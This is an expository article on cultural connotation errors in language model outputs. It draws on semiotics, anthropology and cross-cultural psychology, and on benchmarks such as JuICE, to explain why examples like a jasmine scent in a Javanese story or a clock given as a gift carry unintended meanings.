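# Cultural connotation errors in language model outputs

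## Literal meaning, connotation and thick description

A cultural connotation error is a mistake about what something means to the people of a culture, and a text can contain one even if every fact in it is right. In one example, a language model wrote a story set in Indonesia that called the scent of jasmine "typically a harbinger of peace". Jasmine grows in Indonesia and smells sweet, but many Indonesian readers, Javanese readers in particular, associate a sudden strong smell of jasmine with spirits and death, so to them the sentence suggests a ghost in a scene meant to be calm.

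The example comes from *JuICE* (2026), a collection of model-written texts in which native speakers from four countries marked what struck them as wrong. Researchers at Google, KAIST in South Korea and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia built the collection. They started from the observation that people all over the world now ask language models for stories, ideas and personal messages, and that such writing depends on shared meanings which members of a culture rarely spell out. The idea that an outsider can describe a scene correctly and still miss what it means is much older than language models. Critics and linguists discuss it in terms of denotation and connotation, and anthropologists in terms of thin and thick description.

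### Denotation and connotation

The denotation of a word, object or image is what it literally refers to. Its connotation is the set of symbolic, spiritual or emotional associations it carries for a group of people. "Jasmine" denotes the same plant with small fragrant flowers in Surabaya and in Seattle, but its connotations differ between the two cities.

In *Rhetoric of the image*, the French critic Roland Barthes (1977) used an advertisement for Panzani pasta to work through the distinction between literal meaning and connotation. He chose advertising because advertisers put meanings into a picture on purpose and need customers to get them. The picture shows packets of pasta, a tin, a sachet, tomatoes, onions, peppers and a mushroom coming out of a half-open string bag, in yellows and greens on a red background. To read the caption and the labels, a viewer needs only French. To recognise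 the objects, a viewer needs to know what things like tomatoes and string bags are. Barthes called this layer the literal message, or the denoted image. In the symbolic message, the colours, the vegetables and the Italian-sounding brand name together suggest Italy to a French shopper. Barthes noticed that they would hardly do so to an Italian, for whom these are ordinary groceries. Both shoppers see the same bag, but neither could learn what it suggests to the other by looking at the picture more closely.

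In *Encoding/Decoding*, the cultural theorist Stuart Hall (1980) applied the terms denotation and connotation to television. He thought the distinction was useful only for analysis, because in actual use almost every sign carries both kinds of meaning at once. For Hall, the "literal" meaning of a sign is the one that nearly everybody in a language community takes for granted at a given time, though people tend to treat it as plain reality and connotation as something a culture adds. In an example he borrowed from Barthes, a sweater denotes a warm garment but can also connote the coming of winter, high fashion, an informal way of dressing or, in a romantic context, a long walk in the autumn woods. A writer who mentions a sweater, or jasmine, therefore brings in its associations too, even without having thought of them.

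Hall's broader subject was misunderstanding. The makers of a television programme put meaning into it using one set of conventions, which he called codes, and viewers interpret it using their own. When the codes differ, viewers may take a different meaning from the one the makers intended. This scheme fits language models awkwardly, since no broadcaster was trying to convey a message through the jasmine sentence. But it still describes the reader, because a Javanese reader has a code for the smell of jasmine and applies it to the sentence.

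Hall's writing on news and advertising suggests how a connotation can be an error even when connotations are this open. A sign can carry many meanings, but its readings do not all have equal standing. Every society has preferred readings, which its institutions back and most of its members learn, even if some people contest them. Calling the jasmine sentence an error is therefore a claim about the preferred reading within a certain group of people at a certain time. That claim can be right or wrong, although it is weaker than "Surabaya is on Java" and some Indonesians might dispute it.

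### Thin and thick description

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1968) introduced the phrase "thick description" in *Thinking and Reflecting* and a companion essay, while asking what a person who sits thinking is doing. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) made the phrase famous in *Thick Description*, where he retold Ryle's main example.

Two boys quickly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement, but the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, in a code they both know, without letting the others present in on it. Suppose a third boy practises the same movement at home in front of a mirror so that he can ridicule the wink as clumsy. A thin description is that he is rapidly contracting his right eyelids. A thick description is that he is rehearsing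 a parody of a friend's wink. Both are true, but only the thick one explains what he is doing. Geertz held that anthropologists in the field are above all engaged in thick description, whatever else they do.

He admitted that the example of the winking boys was a little artificial and added a case from his own notes. An informant in Morocco had told him the story in 1968, about events in 1912. Robbers broke into the shop of a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his guests. By local custom Cohen could claim an indemnity of four or five times the value of the stolen goods. The French, who had only just arrived, had banned the trade pacts under which people made such claims, but a French captain told him he could try at his own risk. Cohen rode out with an allied sheikh, and after long talks the two sides settled on five hundred sheep. When he came back with the flock, the French did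 not believe his story. They accused him of spying for the rebels, put him in prison and took the sheep. Cohen and the Berbers on both sides saw the sheep as payment of a debt, but the soldiers at the fort saw them as evidence against him.

For the same reason, connotation cannot be determined from physical facts. A list of every molecule in the scent of jasmine would not reveal its associations with peace or ghosts. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025), which explains Geertz to AI researchers, describes meaning as a relation between a symbol and the setting in which somebody interprets it. The same raised thumb signals approval in Western countries and contempt in parts of the Middle East and Africa. The paper also treats the thinness of a description as a matter of degree, which agrees with Hall's doubts about a purely literal level of meaning.

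Geertz considered culture public, because a wink works only if other people share the code. He rejected the idea that these meanings are private feelings, about which nobody can be mistaken. So an Indonesian reader who objects to the jasmine sentence is reporting more than a personal dislike, and another Indonesian reader can confirm or deny the report.

Geertz also rejected the idea that a culture could be written down as a set of rules. The anthropologist Ward Goodenough had defined a society's culture as whatever a person must know or believe in order to behave acceptably in it. On that view, a complete description would be a kind of algorithm, and a stranger who followed it could pass for a native. Such rules would be useful for checking machine-written text, because a computer could apply them. But a checker using the rule "no jasmine in happy scenes set in Java" would wrongly flag a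 wedding scene, since Javanese brides wear jasmine. The objection in JuICE concerns a strong smell that arrives suddenly, in a story whose other details imply a Javanese home, and which the text then explains as a sign of peace. A longer rule could include all of those details, but the next story would need a different rule.

### How a language model comes to write about jasmine

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. To produce a story, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It works from patterns in what people have written, not from its own experience of things such as smells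 or funerals.

People write about winks as winks, and Indonesians write about jasmine and ghosts, so a language model's training text already contains a good deal of thick description. The model is therefore not in quite the same position as the camera in Ryle's example. Kommers and colleagues are hopeful for this reason, and they argue that language models could partly automate the writing of thick descriptions, which until recently only human analysts could do.

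Sonja Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, is more sceptical. She points out that English dominates the training data and brings in its own cultural standpoint as if it were universal. She also argues that systems trained on surface signals miss why a practice makes sense to the people who take part in it. Her example is Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where a man may bet a large part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a bird that is visibly outmatched. The bet is financially absurd, but it is quite a reasonable way to stand by his allies and save face.

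Both views can be right about jasmine. The ghost stories may well have influenced a model, and the model may still finish an English sentence about an evening scent with the association most common in English.

How much this matters depends on the task. Early tests of cultural knowledge mostly used multiple-choice and short-answer questions, which are easy to score because each has a correct answer. For example, a question might ask which flower many Javanese people associate with spirits, and offer jasmine, orchid, hibiscus and rose as choices. The model doesn't have to infer that one of the flowers carries this meaning, or that the meaning is relevant, because the wording of the question makes both clear.

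*JuICE* uses requests for stories, creative ideas and how-to advice because people bring these to language models in everyday life. None of them has a single correct answer that a grader could compare with the response. A request for a story about a boy who visits his grandfather doesn't mention connotation, but the model has to choose the flower, the time of day, the food and the mood, and each choice brings associations that the user never asked about. Connotation matters even more for gift ideas, because a gift's success depends largely on what it means to the recipient. Advice can go wrong in a single detail. For example, a guide to writing friendly messages to colleagues abroad might be sensible throughout but end by recommending a thumbs-up, which can be rude in some countries.

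### Annotators, spans and judges

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. A quiz can be scored with just an answer key, but someone has to read a story to score it. An annotator reads model outputs and marks what is wrong with them, and each exact stretch of text they mark is called a span. In the jasmine story, the span is the nine words from "The scent of jasmine" to "peace". A single grade for the whole story would show that something had bothered the reader, but not what it was.

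Careful reading is slow and expensive, so many researchers now use an LLM-judge, a large language model that evaluates the output of a language model. The judge receives the user's request, the response and instructions about what to look for, and it returns a score, a verdict or a list of text spans. If the judge was trained on much the same text as the model that wrote the response, it may miss that model's connotation errors.

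JuICE introduced the label "cultural connotation error" in May 2026. It adapted its categories of cultural error from *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people in South Asia judged AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. That study joins the two older lines of thought. It takes the point that a picture has connotative as well as denotative meaning from Barthes and Hall, and the words "thin" and "thick", which it applies to ways of testing AI, from Ryle and Geertz. A thin evaluation checks what anyone can observe in the picture, while a thick evaluation draws on what the picture means to people who belong to the culture. Qadri and colleagues want both, and they cite anthropologists who defend thin description as a sound starting point.

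JuICE applies the terms "thin" and "thick" to errors. A thin error is a surface mistake that a reader can check against a rule or a fact, such as a misspelling or a wrong date. A reader can recognise a thick error only by interpreting what something means to people in a culture. The connotation error is a thick error, and JuICE defines it as "mishandling the implicit symbolic weight or emotional resonance of a concept".

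A highlighted phrase with a few sentences of explanation is rather thin description by Geertz's standards. Schmer-Galunder says anthropological fieldwork usually lasts one to three years. JuICE lacks that depth, but it provides 7,470 marked errors of all kinds, which researchers can sort, count and compare with a machine's judgments.

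## How symbolic, emotional and sacred associations differ between cultures

If connotations are public, as Geertz thought, members of a culture should largely agree when asked about them. Psychologists have been asking since the 1950s, mostly with rating scales, and have found that people in very different places feel much the same about most things but disagree strongly about a few. Anthropologists have paid more attention to those few, above all to things a community holds sacred, where a wrong association can offend readers rather than just puzzle them.

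### The semantic differential

The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed the best-known method of measuring connotation, the semantic differential. A respondent sees a word, like "thunder", and rates it on a set of scales between opposite adjectives, such as good and bad, strong and weak, or fast and slow. Each scale has seven positions, which researchers score from −3 to +3. The middle position means neither, and the positions on each side mean slightly, quite and extremely. Some scales make little sense if taken literally, since thunder can't be honest or dishonest, but Osgood wanted to measure how people felt about a thing, not what they knew about it.

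In *Mediational Theory of Meaning*, a textbook chapter on Osgood, Griffin fills in the form for an imaginary man called Keith. Thunder has ruined the best round of golf of Keith's life and frightened him on a plane, but he also remembers a long kiss by the fire while it rumbled outside. He rates thunder as slightly bad, very strong and fast.

People who call something good also tend to call it kind and honest, so these scales measure nearly the same thing. Osgood used factor analysis, a statistical procedure that finds groups of scales whose ratings rise and fall together and replaces each group with a single dimension. He kept finding the same three dimensions: evaluation (how good or bad something feels), potency (how strong or weak) and activity (how lively or quiet). According to Griffin, evaluation accounts for about half of the meaning the method detects and potency for another quarter,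 while less than a tenth falls outside the three dimensions.

Each concept therefore ends up with three numbers, and a researcher can treat it as a point in a three-dimensional space. When two groups have rated the same concept, the straight-line distance between their points measures how differently they feel about it. If E, P and A are a group's average ratings for evaluation, potency and activity, the distance is

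d = √[(E₁ − E₂)² + (P₁ − P₂)² + (A₁ − A₂)²]

Suppose that two groups rated "a sudden smell of jasmine at night". The numbers below are invented.

| Invented ratings | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Group 2 | −1.0 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Difference | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The squared differences are 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 14, and the square root of 14 is about 3.7. The largest distance the scales allow is about 10.4, but real groups never come close to it.

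The three numbers from a semantic differential can show that two groups feel differently about jasmine, but finding out why requires asking them. Group 2's ratings show that it finds the smell unpleasant and powerful, but they don't show that it associates the smell with ghosts. People who thought of a neighbour's overpowering perfume might have given the same ratings.

### Osgood's atlas

Osgood's early subjects were Americans, so he and colleagues around the world tested whether people elsewhere judged things along the same dimensions. *Cross-cultural universals of affective meaning* (Osgood, May and Miron, 1975) presents the results. The sociologist David Heise later reanalysed part of the data in *Cultural variations in sentiments* (2014), which also describes how the team collected it.

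To avoid imposing English adjectives, the researchers asked local people in each of 21 communities which adjectives came to mind for 100 familiar concepts, such as mother, danger and thunder, and then asked for their opposites. This produced 50 scales in each community's own language. Two hundred teenage boys rated the 100 concepts on these scales, and the team analysed all 1,050 scales together. Evaluation, potency and activity emerged again, and every community had scales belonging to each. In a second stage, 40 teenage boys in each place rated 620 concepts on a shorter form. The researchers added nine more cultures and compiled the results into an atlas of feelings about subjects ranging from kinship to the weather.

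Much of the atlas was lost after Osgood fell ill and his project broke up. But Heise had bought a printout covering 17 of the 30 cultures at the university bookshop in 1978, and he scanned it after he retired in 2001. He calculated the distance between every pair of cultures for every concept. The median distance for a typical concept was 1.1 or 1.2, slightly more than the difference between calling something slightly good and quite good. Cultures agreed closely about "person" and "stranger" and much less about "army" and "wine". The largest distance was 5.0, between Germany and Malaysia, for wine. Most Malays are Muslims and Islam forbids alcohol, which probably explains much of the difference.

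To test whether 1.1 was small, Heise created 17 imaginary cultures by replacing each concept's rating in a real culture with one drawn at random from that culture's ratings of other concepts. The imaginary cultures were further apart than the real ones. In all 17 real cultures, people felt that mothers and children were good and that mothers were stronger than children, and no culture rated soldiers as badly as another culture rated enemies. He suggests that most people share a core of feelings about things, which each culture modifies in its own way.

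The atlas is less reliable as a guide because its raters were all teenage boys, in about 1960, who rated single words without context. It also lacks ratings for some of the most emotionally charged concepts. Local researchers left out some because they were too inflammatory to ask about, and in seven societies nobody rated "homosexual".

A newer study, *Affective Meaning, Concreteness, and Subjective Frequency Norms for Indonesian Words*, compares Indonesian, American and Spanish ratings of the same 637 words. Indonesian and American ratings of how pleasant the words were had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was only 0.58 for how exciting or calming the words were, and 0.64 for how much in control they made people feel. American and Spanish ratings agreed more closely on all three (0.91, 0.76 and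 0.73). So an English-language association is usually a fair guide to whether Indonesians like something, but a poorer guide to whether it excites or overpowers them.

Small differences in feeling might still change how people behave. Heise used a computer model of social interaction to predict how a shopkeeper would greet a customer, based on each culture's ratings of "storekeeper" and "most people". The predicted greetings ranged from that of an equal, using the ratings from Iran and Malaysia, to a servile one, using those from Yugoslavia. This is a simulation whose equations came from American data, so it can't establish how Yugoslav shopkeepers behaved. But it illustrates why a scene can feel foreign to a reader who wouldn't object to any single word in it.

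### Colours and words for emotions

Guides to cultural symbolism often discuss colours, and there is now good evidence about the emotions people associate with them. Jonauskaite, Abu-Akel and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Patterns in Color-Emotion Associations*, surveyed 4,598 people in 30 nations online, in 22 native languages. Participants saw the names of 12 colours, one at a time, above a wheel of 20 emotions. They could select any number of emotions for each colour, including none, and selected three on average.

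The researchers calculated how often people in each nation linked each colour with each emotion, then compared that pattern with the combined pattern for the other 29 nations. The correlations ranged from 0.68 for Egypt to 0.94 for Spain, with an average of 0.88. Pairs of individual nations agreed somewhat less, with an average correlation of 0.78. Nearly everywhere, people linked black with sadness, red with both love and anger, and pink with joy.

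A correlation this high can hide differences that matter to a storyteller, because it covers 240 pairs of colours and emotions, and many of them, such as red and shame, are rarely linked anywhere. A nation can therefore match the global pattern on nearly all the pairs and still differ sharply on one or two. Chinese participants linked white with sadness, though they also linked it with relief, as people did elsewhere. Greeks linked purple with sadness, while most other nations linked it with pleasant emotions. Egyptians didn't link yellow with joy. Jonauskaite and colleagues think the Chinese and Greek results probably reflect mourning customs, since people in China commonly wear white at funerals and Greeks in mourning sometimes wear dark purple.

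The researchers also trained a program to predict each participant's nation from the 240 answers alone. It was correct for 34.4 per cent of participants, compared with 9.7 per cent for always choosing the most common nation. It correctly classified 81 per cent of Nigerians but only 7 per cent of Spaniards. Associations were more similar between nations with related languages and, to a lesser degree, between nations close to each other, but these two factors together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in similarity.

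Emotion words such as "anger" and "regret" may not mean the same thing in every language, even when translated with care. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, used a database of 2,474 languages to look for colexification, where one word covers two concepts. In Persian, for example, one word means both grief and regret, while in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, one word means both grief and anxiety. If speakers tend to use one word for things that seem alike to them, then grief is closer to regret for Persian speakers and closer to anxiety for speakers of the Dargwa dialect.

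Researchers drew a network of 24 emotion concepts for each of 20 language families, linking concepts that shared a word. They then scored how closely the clusters in each pair of families matched, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the match expected by chance. The average score was 0.09, compared with 0.35 for colour concepts analysed the same way. Anger clustered with envy in one Caucasian family, but with hate and pride in the Austronesian family, which includes Javanese and Indonesian. Some Austronesian languages use one word for both pity and love.

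The two scores measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the colour survey. Jackson and colleagues also found that languages in every family they could test mainly separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, or intense ones from calm ones. These distinctions are close to Osgood's evaluation and activity. A shared word is also only indirect evidence that speakers see two meanings as similar. English uses "funny" for both amusing and strange things, but English speakers seldom confuse the two. Still, the result suggests that a model that writes an Indonesian love scene by translating the emotions of an English one may choose words that have the right dictionary meaning but are associated with different emotions.

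### Where particular meanings come from

Averages can't explain why a given thing carries a given meaning. For some symbols the history is known, and it is often quite accidental.

White became a colour of mourning in China because mourners gave up dyed and finished clothing for plain hemp, which is whitish. The *Yili*, an ancient Chinese handbook of ritual, sets out grades of hemp mourning dress, with coarser fabric for closer relatives. The white wedding dress of Europe and America is much more recent. Brides there wore many colours until well into the nineteenth century, and Queen Victoria did much to make white fashionable when she married in it in 1840. Chinese brides traditionally wear red, a colour of good fortune, but many now also wear a white dress for part of the wedding day. A white dress in a story set in Shanghai could therefore suit a wedding or a funeral, depending on its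 cut.

In France the chrysanthemum is associated with death. It flowers in late autumn, when families visit relatives' graves for All Saints' Day, and the anthropologist Jack Goody (1993) describes in *The Culture of Flowers* how awkward this makes it as a present for a French host. In Japan the same flower is the emblem of the imperial family, and a stylised chrysanthemum with sixteen petals appears on the cover of every Japanese passport. But the Japanese also put white chrysanthemums on funeral altars, so a list that gave the flower one meaning per country would be wrong about Japan.

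Several Chinese symbols began as puns. The words for "bat" and "good fortune" are both pronounced *fú*, so bats decorate Chinese porcelain, robes and furniture, and a group of five stands for five blessings. Terese Tse Bartholomew (2006) catalogues hundreds of such visual puns in *Hidden Meanings in Chinese Art*. In Christian Europe, artists gave bats' wings to devils. Dante's Satan, in the last canto of the *Inferno*, has featherless wings like a bat's.

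The words for "four" and "death" differ only in tone in Mandarin and Cantonese, and they also sound alike in Japanese and Korean, which borrowed both from Chinese. In *Superstition in the Housing Market* (2014), the economists Nicole Fortin, Andrew Hill and Jeff Huang tested whether this association affected house prices around Vancouver. In neighbourhoods with an unusually large share of Chinese residents, houses whose number ended in four sold for 2.2 per cent less than similar houses, and those ending in eight, which sounds like a word for getting rich, sold for 2.5 per cent more.

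In Mandarin, the phrase for giving someone a clock sounds the same as the phrase for attending a parent's deathbed. In January 2015 a British transport minister, Susan Kramer, gave the mayor of Taipei a pocket watch. BBC News reported that he joked to journalists about selling it for scrap, and that Kramer apologised, saying that in Britain a watch was precious because nothing mattered more than time. The pun applies only to clocks, because watches have a different name. Even clocks have sometimes been welcome gifts. The Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci won favour at the Chinese court in 1601 by presenting chiming clocks, and later emperors collected them by the hundred.

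Meanings that began as puns are especially easy to lose in English. Nothing about the word "clock" suggests a deathbed, so a writer has to know the association already. Meanings that depend on an idiom are also easy to lose. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The “Knowledge–Behavior Gap” in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* that a green hat implies in China that a man's wife is unfaithful, but has good associations in Saudi Arabia.

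### The sacred and the unclean

People in Taipei saw the watch as an unlucky present, not a sacred object, and a joke and an apology settled the matter. Some associations are much more serious, but a low evaluation score doesn't show the difference.

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1912), in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life*, argued that every religion divides the world into the sacred and the profane. A community sets sacred things apart and protects them with prohibitions, and everything else is profane and must be kept away from them. This division differs from the one between good and bad, and it doesn't depend on a thing's own properties, so a rock, a tree or a piece of wood can be sacred. One of Durkheim's main examples, which he knew only from books, was the *churinga* of the Arrernte people in Australia, pieces of wood or polished stone that women and uninitiated men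 may not touch or, in most circumstances, see. According to Durkheim, only the mark of the clan's totem distinguishes them from ordinary wood and stone. He compared the totem to a flag, a piece of cloth for which a soldier may die.

Later anthropologists found the line between sacred and ordinary things less sharp than this. E. E. Evans-Pritchard (1965), in *Theories of Primitive Religion*, objected that the two mixed freely among the Azande of central Africa. Azande families made offerings at an ancestor shrine in the middle of the homestead, and at other times leaned their spears against it. A story in which a man props his spear on the family shrine would be accurate for the Azande, but an outsider who knew only that shrines were sacred might well mark it as an error.

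A taboo is something that a community treats as forbidden or offensive to do, say or give. Many taboos protect the sacred, but others concern things people find unclean. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas offered an explanation for taboos about uncleanness, starting from the old saying that dirt is matter out of place. Shoes are not dirty in themselves, but they are dirty on a dining table. So the idea of dirt implies a system of where things belong, and people are disgusted when something breaches it.

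Douglas argued that the biblical book of Leviticus treats the pig as unclean because it falls between categories. The Israelites kept cattle, sheep and goats, which have split hooves and chew the cud, and these animals defined what a proper food animal was like. The pig has split hooves but doesn't chew the cud. An animal that doesn't fit a category can also be revered. The Lele people, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, knew the pangolin as an animal that has scales like a fish but climbs trees and bears one baby at a time, as humans do. They made it the centre of a fertility cult, and only initiates could eat it.

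The theory has had serious critics. Marvin Harris (1974), in *Cows, Pigs, Wars and Witches*, explained the ban on pork in practical terms: pigs need shade and water, eat much the same food as people, and were a luxury in the dry Middle East. Douglas herself later abandoned much of her reading of Leviticus. The more general point, that a taboo usually belongs to a system, has lasted. Someone who has memorised "no pork" as an isolated fact may still suggest gelatine sweets or a pigskin wallet as a gift for an observant Muslim.

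### Knowledge that outsiders should not have

Some communities restrict who may see or know about a sacred thing. Anangu, the Aboriginal owners of Uluru in central Australia, run the national park there jointly with the Australian government and hold a majority on its board. The park asks visitors not to photograph certain places around the base of the rock. According to its guidance, the rock's features there are like sacred scripture for Anangu and record knowledge that only particular people may see, and only at the place itself. Some sites are for men and others for women, so an Anangu person who even accidentally sees a picture of the wrong site can breach the restriction.

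When the national park's board voted in 2017 to stop tourists from climbing Uluru, its chairman, Sammy Wilson, an Anangu man, called the rock "an extremely important place, not a playground or theme park like Disneyland". Many of the climbers presumably meant no disrespect. They saw Uluru as a challenge or a place to enjoy the view, much as holiday brochures present mountains.

Unlike with jasmine and clocks, better information doesn't solve the problem here. An accurate, detailed description of a restricted place would offend more than a vague one. Made-up details wouldn't be safe either, since they would add falsehoods to something that Anangu regard as scripture. The respectful course is to leave the passage out, which requires the writer to know that the restriction exists.

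### Why putting a price on a sacred thing offends

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock studied Durkheim's idea experimentally. He defined a sacred value as one that a community treats as so important that its members may not compare it with ordinary goods, especially money. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as the lives of two children.

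In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In one version of the story, he could spend a million dollars to save a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant, or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. In another, there was only one liver, and he had to choose between that boy and another who was equally sick. The researchers also varied what he decided, and whether he found the decision easy or thought about it for a long time.

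People thought better of Robert if he agonised over which of two boys to save, but worse of him if he took his time choosing between Johnny and the money, even if he saved Johnny in the end, because he had treated a child's life as something that might be worth less than a million dollars. Participants who read about him hesitating over the money also became more willing to volunteer for a campaign to promote organ donation, as if they had to clean themselves after thinking about it. Tetlock calls this moral cleansing.

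The participants were Americans, and communities differ in what they hold sacred, but a similar reaction appears elsewhere. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented possible peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinians. Some deals required people to give up something they considered sacred, such as part of the land or the refugees' right of return. Adding money to the deal, which a negotiator might think of as a neutral sweetener, made people who held the value sacred angrier and more inclined to support violence. They became less angry and less inclined to support violence when the other side made a symbolic sacrifice, such as giving up a sacred claim of its own.

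A list of advantages and disadvantages is usually a considerate way to give advice, but it assumes the items can be compared. Suppose someone asks what to do with a grandparent's prayer beads, and the answer weighs their sentimental value against their likely auction price. Even if the answer advises keeping them, by analogy with Robert, some readers would still be offended that it mentioned the price at all.

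### Differences within a country

Researchers and etiquette guides usually sort connotations by country, because survey data is organized that way. Heise was able to test this approach because the surviving part of the atlas includes more than one community from the United States, India and Mexico. He combined the distances for all 620 concepts into a single figure for each pair of cultures. White Americans were 33.57 from Black Americans and 32.8 from Germans. The difference between these figures is too small to mean much, so White Americans were about as far from Black Americans as from people in another country who spoke a different language. The ratings date from a time when the law still segregated much of American life, and the figures might well be different today.

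New Delhi and Calcutta were also further apart than many pairs of nations. Mexico City and Yucatán were closer, though far from identical. Heise mapped the 17 cultures, placing similar ones close together. The mainly Muslim societies were scattered across the map, as were the mainly Christian ones. Cultures from the same region were mostly scattered too, although the three European ones lay near each other. Heise concluded that none of geography, nationality or religion explained which cultures had similar emotional associations.

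That conclusion covers the whole list of concepts, most of which have nothing to do with faith, but religion can matter enormously for particular ones. God, prophet, prayer and religion were among the concepts on which Iran and then-communist Yugoslavia differed most, and the Iranians rated all four more favourably. Smaller groups also have their own taboos. He and colleagues give the example of the Tu, an ethnic minority in China, who avoid the meat of horses, mules and donkeys, a taboo most people in China don't share.

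Even people of the same religion in the same country may disagree about a sacred animal. For *Religion in India*, the Pew Research Center (2021) interviewed almost 30,000 Indian adults. Nationally, 72 per cent of Hindus said that a person who eats beef cannot be a Hindu, but in the south only about half did. A beef curry at a Hindu family's table is shocking in a story set in Uttar Pradesh, but may pass without comment in one set in Kerala, where many Hindus eat beef.

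Colour associations differ little with age or gender. Jonauskaite and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 between age groups, and of 0.99 between men and women. The meanings of newer symbols can vary much more between generations. Echo Huang (2017), a journalist at Quartz, reported that older people in China send the plain smiling emoji to be friendly, while many younger people read it as contempt or barely concealed irritation.

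The setting can change a meaning even for a single person. The Azande treat a shrine as sacred during an offering and use it as a spear rack afterwards, and a Japanese traveller doesn't think of funerals when she shows the chrysanthemum on her passport. Jasmine's meaning in Java also depends on the setting. *JuICE* connects its scent there with ceremonies as well as funerals. Javanese people make up about two-fifths of Indonesia's population. The rest belong to hundreds of other ethnic groups, and a reader from Papua or North Sumatra may have no particular feelings about jasmine.

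## What counts as a cultural connotation error

A sentence about jasmine may unsettle a Javanese reader while a reader from Papua barely notices it, so calling it an error requires deciding whose reading counts. *JuICE* judges each text from the perspective of the country in the user's request, wherever the user lives. If an American asks for a story set in Indonesia, the jasmine counts as an error even if she sees nothing wrong with it, just as a wrong date in Indonesian history would count even if she missed it.

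JuICE also sorts errors into eight categories, one of which is the cultural connotation error. Other researchers have drawn up similar schemes, such as TALES for stories set in India.

### Missed meanings and unintended baggage

JuICE's short definition of a cultural connotation error is mishandling symbolic weight or emotional resonance. A longer version of the definition separates two kinds of failure. In one, the model misses a deep symbolic, spiritual or sentimental meaning, for example by treating a sacred object as a trivial commodity. In the other, the text carries "unintended negative baggage through subtle framing and word choice".

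The jasmine sentence is an example of a missed meaning. The story calls the grandfather *Kakek* and mentions a *pendopo*, the open-sided pavilion of a traditional Javanese house. The explanation attached to the span cites both words as signs of a Javanese setting, though *pendopo* is the better clue because *Kakek* is the ordinary Indonesian word for grandfather. The explanation also mentions that people use jasmine at funerals, when they wash the body and scatter flowers, but it focuses on jasmine's association with spirits, which can make a scene reverent as well as spooky.

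Elsewhere, the paper describes the example a little differently. In that description, which doesn't mention ghosts, the story treats jasmine as a pleasant city smell and misses its associations with funerals and ceremonies. Both accounts agree that "pleasant" is wrong but differ about the correct meaning, which is often harder to supply.

JuICE's other example is a sentence about a Black man in his late forties who towers over the teenagers around him and whose voice is rough from years of shouting over factory noise. It ends by saying that he "didn't seem like the obvious choice for a tutor". According to the explanation, readers can take this to mean that a Black man with a background in manual work is unlikely to be a suitable tutor, which risks reinforcing stereotypes about race and class. The explanation acknowledges that the sentence may be meant to reflect other people's prejudice,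 but nothing in the narration clearly marks it that way.

The smell of jasmine already had a meaning in Java, and the model gave it a different one. That error gets a custom wrong but insults nobody. The tutor sentence can insult people because it lists a man's race, size, voice and job and then presents him as an unlikely teacher, though it gets no custom wrong. Training a model to avoid racial stereotypes might prevent many errors like the tutor sentence but probably none like the jasmine one. A single count of both kinds would not show which kind a model makes.

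### The South Asian workshops

The category comes from workshops that Qadri and colleagues held with 37 people: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Each participant first wrote requests for AI-generated pictures that combined a local identity with a landmark or event, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the pictures, and the participants commented on whether each one represented their culture well. The researchers deliberately didn't define "good" or "representation". The participants then compared their reactions in workshops of about four hours, in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India.

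The researchers grouped what people said into five dimensions:

- **Incorrectness** concerns things that have one right form. Sri Lankan participants could not get the model to draw the Lotus Tower, the country's tallest structure, correctly.
- **Missingness** is the absence of things people expect. One Sri Lankan complained that none of the pictures had a beach, although the country is an island.
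- **Specificity** is whether a detail belongs to the viewer's own region or group. An Indian participant could tell from the style of some saris that they looked northern and "mainstream".
- **Coherence** is whether the parts of a picture belong together. A Pakistani participant said that women go to the Press Club to protest, but the women in the picture wore jewellery and looked as if they had come for a picnic.
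- **Connotation** is what a picture suggests beyond what it shows.

People needed little cultural knowledge to spot incorrectness, a task the researchers compare to pattern recognition. They needed much more to judge coherence or connotation, and they often could not put that knowledge into words. When asked why a picture felt wrong, three participants said something like "there's a vibe", and another said "there's an energy".

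A reader may be right to object to a connotation without being able to explain why, as native speakers often are about grammar, but a vague objection is hard for others to confirm. JuICE's annotators had to write an explanation for every span they marked, so the collection probably favours connotations that people can put into words, such as "this smell means a ghost", over those they sense but can't explain.

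### From stereotypes to symbols

The connotations raised in the workshops mostly concerned how outsiders see South Asians. A Pakistani man objected that everyone in the pictures had a beard, when another man in the room had none and his own was very small. He also noticed that some pictures had no women, and said it was as if Pakistanis were "from the 19th century". An Indian participant connected saris with an old-fashioned idea of Indian women. Some objects suggested poverty to participants, although nothing in the pictures was literally about it. Qadri and colleagues report no complaints about ghosts, mourning or bad luck under this heading.

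JuICE's definition of a cultural connotation error puts symbolic weight first. It also covers negative baggage, which includes stereotypes only when they are subtle. If a text openly attributes a trait to a whole population, JuICE counts it as a specificity error instead.

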